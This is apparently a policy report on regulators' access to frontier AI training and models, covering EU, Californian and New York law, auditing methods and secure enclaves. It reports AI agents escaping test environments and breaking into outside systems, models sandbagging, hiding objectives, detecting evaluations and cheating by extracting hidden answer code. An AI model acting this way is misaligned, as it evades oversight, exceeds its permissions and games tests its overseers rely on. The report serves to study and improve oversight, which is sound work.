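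A regulator learns from a notice that a training run exists, sometimes before the run has finished. If a run is undeclared, the Commission has to hear about it from someone else. Employees are an obvious source, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Developers must also keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) says the file must include the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained and cleaned it, the number of data points, the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. The file describes much of what a regulator would want to know about how a developer trained a model, but the developer doesn't have to hand over the data, and the annex doesn't require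 it to save the checkpoints and logs that would make up a training transcript.

A developer that doesn't know how much energy it used may estimate the energy entry from its compute, in which case regulators can't use that entry to check the reported compute.

### What the Commission may inspect

Under the current text of the Act, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

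For an evaluation, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send inputs to another and receive outputs, so on its own it gives black-box access. The Act explicitly covers source code but doesn't mention weights.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) states that access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. On paper, the EU can therefore demand white-box access. A developer might argue that an implementing regulation cannot add what the Act left out. The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover weights, but the Court of Justice would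 make the final decision.

The regulation also tries to prevent less obvious kinds of obstruction. The Commission may set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection, because a developer could formally comply while offering one so slow that serious testing would take months. It may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions would learn which dangers the Commission was looking for, and might train the next version to do well on those questions. But logs also help a company notice when someone is stealing its weights, and the regulation allows the Commission to disable them only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

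The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify a demand for weights if API access were enough. Even the fullest access is to a model, and the regulation's list doesn't include training data, abandoned branches of a run or other models the company may have trained, although the Commission might see some of these in practice through employee-level access. The Commission still depends on the developer's records for most of the history of a training run.

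### How the EU protects what it sees

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Before it does, it must assess whether they have proper security procedures, and they must commit to keeping what they learn confidential. It must also consider any ownership, staffing or financial ties between an expert and a developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because the people who know these models best have often worked with the companies that make them.

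Stricter rules apply once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. It may not disclose business secrets from its file except under set procedures. It can require whoever supplied a document to mark the secret parts, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. It can also disclose something over the owner's objection, but it must give a week's notice first and wait at least another week after a formal decision.

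The accused company has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include secrets belonging to someone else, such as a rival or a company its model attacked. The regulation therefore gives unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, an arrangement familiar from competition law. These advisers may not pass the contents on to the company that hired them, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

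These protections are all legal. They deter leaks by people who can be punished for breaking a signed commitment, but they don't protect against intruders. The Commission suffered a serious cyberattack less than three months after its new powers began. The regulation does not require the Commission to copy anything, so examining sensitive material on the developer's own machines would be safer.

### What the Commission can do about a problem

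Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk identified in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can act before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the rules, and keep a model off the market in the meantime. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

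The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission sends an information request, asks for access to a model or opens a proceeding, up to a normal limit of ten years. Few developers are likely to keep full records of a training run for that long unless told to. A regulator that expects to investigate old runs would do well to ask developers early to keep the records, or at least to provide commitments to them.

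### How the EU has used its powers

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers and to use its formal powers when dialogue has not been enough.

In late August 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent its first formal requests that week to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered how developers protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

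The Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize them for failing to do so until a year later. In the meantime, many companies published only sketchy information, and some published none. The Commission sent its copyright requests to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions. If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine for not replying.

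In an October interview with the news service European Newsroom, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies, and later reporting has focused on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those two requests followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests included a question about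 whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The EU has the right to inspect source code and weights, but it has not reported using that right. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

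A legal dispute may determine how useful these powers are. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests inside the companies. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could be notified of a large training run and still have little power over the model until its release, although companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before that. The Commission's reading seems more natural for a law that requires notice before training is finished. But the exemption is in the text, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover has a strong incentive to argue that it applies.

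Staffing also limits what the AI Office can examine. Its unit for evaluating frontier models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. They can read answers to questionnaires from 30 companies, but they probably couldn't do deep white-box evaluations of more than a few models a year without relying heavily on outside experts.

### What American states require

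California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them.

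Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. This tells officials something about models before release, though only through the developer's own summary. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

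SB 53 does not give officials the right to test a model or to see its code, data or weights. It also does not require a developer to tell the state that a training run has begun.

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, also inspired by California's SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to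 implement that law.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face break-in looks like exactly the sort of event an incident-reporting law should catch. Yet it did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The reason lies in the definition. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

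- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

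The break-in injured nobody and did not do damage on that scale, so the first three do not apply. The last is the closest fit, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and the agents were in an evaluation when they broke out. Someone could argue that the exclusion should not apply because the evaluation was designed to test hacking skill. But the developer first judges whether an event qualifies, and its lawyers are unlikely to choose the reading that creates a duty to report.

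Excluding evaluations is partly justified. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that made them report every instance would flood the state with reports and discourage testing. But the exclusion depends on the test's purpose, whereas what mattered here was that its effects reached someone else's computers. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, regardless of what the developer was doing or whether anyone was hurt. Such a rule would have covered both of the summer's incidents.

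California officials learned of the break-in because OpenAI announced it in July. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act.

### Washington's lapsed reporting duty

The United States briefly had a federal rule that reached further into training than any of these state laws. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports were to cover current and planned training, the measures protecting it from attack, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

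The order had the advantage of early notice. A federal official would have heard about a large training run before it started, while SB 53 gives the state no notice of one. But the order relied on self-reported figures and created no independent way to check them. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also out of date, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, according to the disclosure by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

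Since then the federal government has argued against new rules, at least abroad. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, speaking for the administration at a G20 meeting, launched principles urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Three weeks later 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory pre-release testing of models by experts with enough access to judge the risks. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers.

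When testing before release is voluntary, a government can lose it at any time. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later the company promised to admit outside evaluators to its offices. The British government had no say in either decision, though both may have been reasonable.

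### Should companies write the standards they report on?

Ziosi and colleagues argue for laws like SB 53. AI changes so fast that writing detailed rules now may lock in bad ones, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can check and use to write better rules later. Published frameworks also let California penalise a company for departing from what it said it would do before releasing a dangerous model.

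Martino Lena objects that the company also decides what is worth writing down. In the EU, she argues, the Code of Practice (a voluntary document that most large developers follow to show compliance) tells developers when to disclose but leaves them wide discretion over what counts as relevant or adequately justified. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI scored the refusal as if the model had completed the task, assuming that it was able to but unwilling. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But the report presents it as a detail of method, when it is also a judgment that underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is worse than overestimating them. Another company could count refusals as failures without having to point that out.

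Her remedy is a public list, maintained by the regulator, of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Each developer would have to state what it chose at each point and why. The regulator could compare the answers across companies and notice when one differed from the rest, but it would not dictate the choices. This seems worth doing and would require companies to reveal few secrets, though it would not show whether a company had actually made the choices it stated.

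The objection is serious but does not defeat the case for disclosure. No regulator yet knows enough to write a complete safety standard for frontier models, and an outdated official standard could be worse than a company's current one. But it is much less clear why companies should control the facts that trigger a report. An official does not need to solve a hard scientific problem to require notice of a large training run, or of a break-in at another company. SB 53 looks weakest on these notice requirements, and legislators could fix them without changing the rest of the law.

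The state laws also provide too little for the "verify" half of the bargain. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The EU has much stronger powers to verify, but even there, the lack of detail in the data summaries suggests that companies take a disclosure duty less seriously when nobody can enforce it.

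The table compares what officials can see at each stage, including under the American order that no longer applies.

| Regime | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of the developer knowing that a model will cross the threshold | Documents on request; lawyers dispute whether the powers reach internal testing | Technical file, public summary of training content, serious-incident reports, and evaluations with access up to source code and weights |
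| California, SB 53 | The developer's published safety framework, but no notice of a run | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Regular summaries of risk from internal use, a public report at release, and critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (due January 2027) | The developer's published safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
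| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Planned training and its security | Training under way and its security | Red-teaming results, and who owned and held the weights |

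## How well can outsiders test a model without holding its weights?

To justify demanding deep access to a model, the European Commission has to know what each level of access would help it find. Most outside testing still uses only the most basic level, where the tester sends questions over the internet and reads the answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Levels of access

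Developers and regulators don't yet share a vocabulary for these levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that they adopt one. The table below combines a scheme from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) with points from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

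| Access | What it helps a tester find | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Dangerous answers, ways around the safeguards, a rough idea of the model's abilities | Answers that a rival could train a copy on, and some training text |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model refused a task or could not do it | Reasoning that makes copying easier |
| Word probabilities | How likely an answer is, without asking hundreds of times | The model's size and design |
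| Fine-tuning through an interface | Abilities that safety training has hidden | Methods for removing the safeguards |
| Internal activations | Signs of deception, or of knowledge that the answers don't show | Possibly enough to reconstruct some of the weights |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus weaknesses that only the strongest automated attacks reveal | The model itself |

Word probabilities are useful because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose a model chooses the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers and asks 100 times will typically misestimate that rate by four or five percentage points, while a tester who sees the probabilities can read it directly. The probabilities also expose details of the model's design. In 2024 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed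 that outsiders could use them to work out the width of a commercial model's internal layers.

Testers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, without holding its weights. The tester uploads the examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the tester questions that copy. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training.

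A tester can do much of the testing that access to the weights allows without holding a copy of them. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the tester writes the analysis code, and the developer runs it on its own servers and returns the results. The tester could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Neither arrangement fully protects the weights, because a clever tester could reconstruct them from some results, so someone has to settle disputes about particular requests.

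Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training text and distilled models using only ordinary API access. But distillation takes a lot of answers. The campaigns that American agencies described ran to millions of requests, while many useful tests need only thousands. A developer can therefore cap a tester's queries at a level that makes copying impractical, though it might want a tighter cap on hidden reasoning, because a small sample of that is worth more.

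Testers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. In a week, a tester can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed, so even deep access would be of limited use.

### Is black-box access enough?

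Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model without access to its weights is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. For example, a model with a backdoor might behave well until someone types a particular phrase, and a tester could ask millions of questions without using that phrase.

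White-box access offers other kinds of evidence. Suppose a regulator worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester with black-box access can only compare the model's answers to users who present themselves as liberal or conservative, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's activations distinguish the two groups at all. If they don't, the model is unlikely to treat the groups differently, even on questions the tester didn't ask.

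Testers who have the weights can also make stronger attacks, because they can calculate rather than guess which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues also want testers to see documentation, code and data, which they call "outside-the-box" access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Questioning a finished model would probably not have revealed it.

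Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it shows how the system behaves, works on any kind of model and exposes little. They then ask when an auditor needs more. The two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Regulators need to know how much an audit gains in practice from deeper access, and researchers have begun to measure this by hiding things in models and asking testers to find them.

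In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. This fits the case against black-box testing, but one failed team is a small sample. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, which matters to a regulator who might get only one of them.

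In a harder game, testers did badly even with deep access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It left the other three honest, but gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

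The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but it classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Training on a single correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but honest models sometimes improved too, so the team couldn't tell which were sandbagging. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do may care more about recovering the hidden ability, which fine-tuning through an interface would be enough to do, than about identifying which models hide it. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that chooses to underperform.

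Black-box methods did best in a larger experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

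Tools that read or altered activations helped a little on the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on the models trained hardest not to confess. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model began confessing to faults it didn't have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with the milder training against confession. No white-box tool helped the agent find it.

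These results may overstate how well black-box methods compare with white-box ones, because a more capable investigator could make better use of activations. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that a tester with white-box access has tested a model more thoroughly than one without it. The regulator could also ask for the controls that worked best in these tests, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer or dropping the chat format. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these controls, but they expose far less than the weights would.

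### Can more queries make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues treat access as one of a tester's three resources, along with queries and computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the tester. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, its number of queries and its size, and ran every combination 64 times.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated evidence | Detecting lies |
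|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24, 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then internal states at six depths |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
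| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. More queries cut the probe's average error in estimating such a gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

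Access mattered little because the gap between the two groups' averages depends only on outputs, which a black-box tester already sees. The difficulty is estimating those averages from a limited sample. With 50 yes-or-no answers from each group, a simple estimate of the gap is typically off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes four times as many answers.

A dishonest developer could also manipulate the evidence by answering one query with the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute so that it reversed the model's answer but kept a similar level of confidence. They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

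The probe scored about 0.50 when it had only the model's yes-or-no prediction, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input a further 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers discard, so it can reveal a mismatch with the query. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

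In this experiment, the internal readings were real but came from the wrong input. A developer could also fabricate the readings. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than flipping an answer, because the readings from many layers would have to be consistent with one another, but a tester would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fabrication.

The lie-detection experiments used real language models and a public collection of their lies. In the training examples, a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Queries could replace some of this access but not quite all of it. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with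 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

The averages hide large differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the reply text. A regulator that based its access rule on Gemma would require too little access to Mistral.

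The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, probes on Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made scores on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie too well. A real tester wouldn't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

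The small classifiers in the other two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 weights each. They can show why a kind of evidence is or isn't useful. For example, a black-box tester who gets a single plausible answer to the wrong question has no way of noticing the mistake, whatever the model's size. But these classifiers can't show how many queries a tester would need for a frontier model, or which of its layers would reveal the most. A frontier model also writes long answers, which give a tester more to compare than a yes or no.

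Goyal and colleagues measured only what their own probes could do, so better methods might get more from the same access. However, their trade-off charts plot the best of 64 runs, and a tester with one attempt couldn't count on doing as well. Regulators can still use the study's general lesson, which is to specify access, queries and computing together, according to what they want to find out. If a developer refuses to reveal activations, a regulator measuring fairness can accept more queries instead, but one that suspects the developer of tampering with the answers shouldn't.

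### Testing with secrets on both sides

Testers, like developers, have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that when a tester uses an API, the developer can usually read every question. The developer could train its next model on those questions, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how they ran. An AI developer could cheat more easily by swapping in a different version of the model, since it knows when a test is taking place and controls the machines.

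Confidential evaluation uses a secure enclave to protect both sides. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how it would work:

1. The tester and the regulator agree on the questions and on a program to score the answers.
2. The enclave starts up and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the enclave's software and its public key. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
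3. The developer and the tester check the attestation. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the tester does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. Neither side sees the other's files.
5. The enclave releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties this to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and goes into a public log.

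The fingerprints also guard against model swapping. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave, it can block any model that doesn't match the one in the log. All of this depends on trusting the company that made the hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, which ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%, partly because of the compression.

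The delay would matter more to a regulator than the cost. A test of 10,000 questions with 200-token answers would cost only about $116 in the enclave, but it would take more than twelve days instead of three hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times, but note that such enclaves could not yet span several chips. A frontier model needs several chips because its weights are far too large for one.

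Pilot tests have moved from public material to a commercial model. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later identified the stand-in as GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has at most 1.5 billion parameters. Bucknall and colleagues note that the method could run only benchmarks, and that the tester could see the model's architecture.

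In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such evaluation of a proprietary model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite. Its partners included OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works. The pilot shows that a company will put a commercial model through a test whose questions the company can't read. Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models, so it's still unclear whether the method works for the largest ones. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

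An enclave that releases only a score works well for a fixed list of questions but much less well for red-teaming, because a red-teamer has to read the answers to decide what to try next. An automated investigator like the one in AuditBench could in principle work inside the enclave and report only its conclusions, but the developer would then have to accept them without seeing the evidence.

Outsiders can also get answers about training data without seeing it. With OpenMined's PySyft software, the owner loads the data onto a server, and a researcher sends in a question and gets back an answer, according to the UK government page *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial on a non-public dataset held by EleutherAI, a research group. A regulator could use PySyft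 to ask how many documents about dangerous pathogens a dataset contains. It would still need separate evidence that the developer had trained the model on that dataset.

### What a test of the finished model leaves open

Testing a model provides little evidence about how it was trained, however deep the access. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that red-teaming can't verify whether a company fine-tuned a model as agreed, or even whether it is serving the version it claims to. Occasionally a tester gets a model to reproduce a long passage from a text, which is good evidence that the developer trained on it. But failing to extract a passage doesn't show that the text wasn't used, because models memorise only some of their training data.

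Test results are also harder to interpret when outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Researchers presented GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a graphics language as a sign of its intelligence. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the feat is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. Similarly, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge might mean that the model can reason about new threats, or only that the answers were in its training data.

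Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose attaching conditions to every finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

A more fundamental problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 the non-profit AI lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt to the person they think they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, so a tester who can read the reasoning gets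 less warning than before.

Enclaves hide test questions from the developer, but the model still processes them and may detect that they are a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, and a regulator would want samples of ordinary use as a check on its tests. Those samples come from the developer's own records, which contain customers' private conversations.

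METR, the independent evaluator, had a related difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, and it could see the raw reasoning. METR estimates the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left those attempts out.

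METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others partly from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the independent test relied in part on the developer's own evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned in training to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

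## What does bank supervision show about confidential access?

Bank supervisors have the kind of access to a company's internal systems that METR thinks AI evaluators need. American examiners can see almost everything inside a bank, and the law protects the bank's secrets by restricting what examiners may disclose. They have worked this way since the 1860s, so AI regulators have a long but mixed record to learn from. In the best-documented failures, examiners had found many of the problems but did too little about them.

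### How supervisors see inside a bank

Every American bank files a standard quarterly report on its loans, deposits, losses and capital. All banks use the same definitions, so supervisors can compare banks and notice when a figure changes. Most of this report is public. The largest banks also send their supervisors confidential figures on their funding every working day.

Supervisors then check the figures in person. Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing the examiners is a crime. Examiners usually come every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In September 2026 regulators extended the 18-month cycle to banks with up to $6 billion in assets, double the previous limit, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

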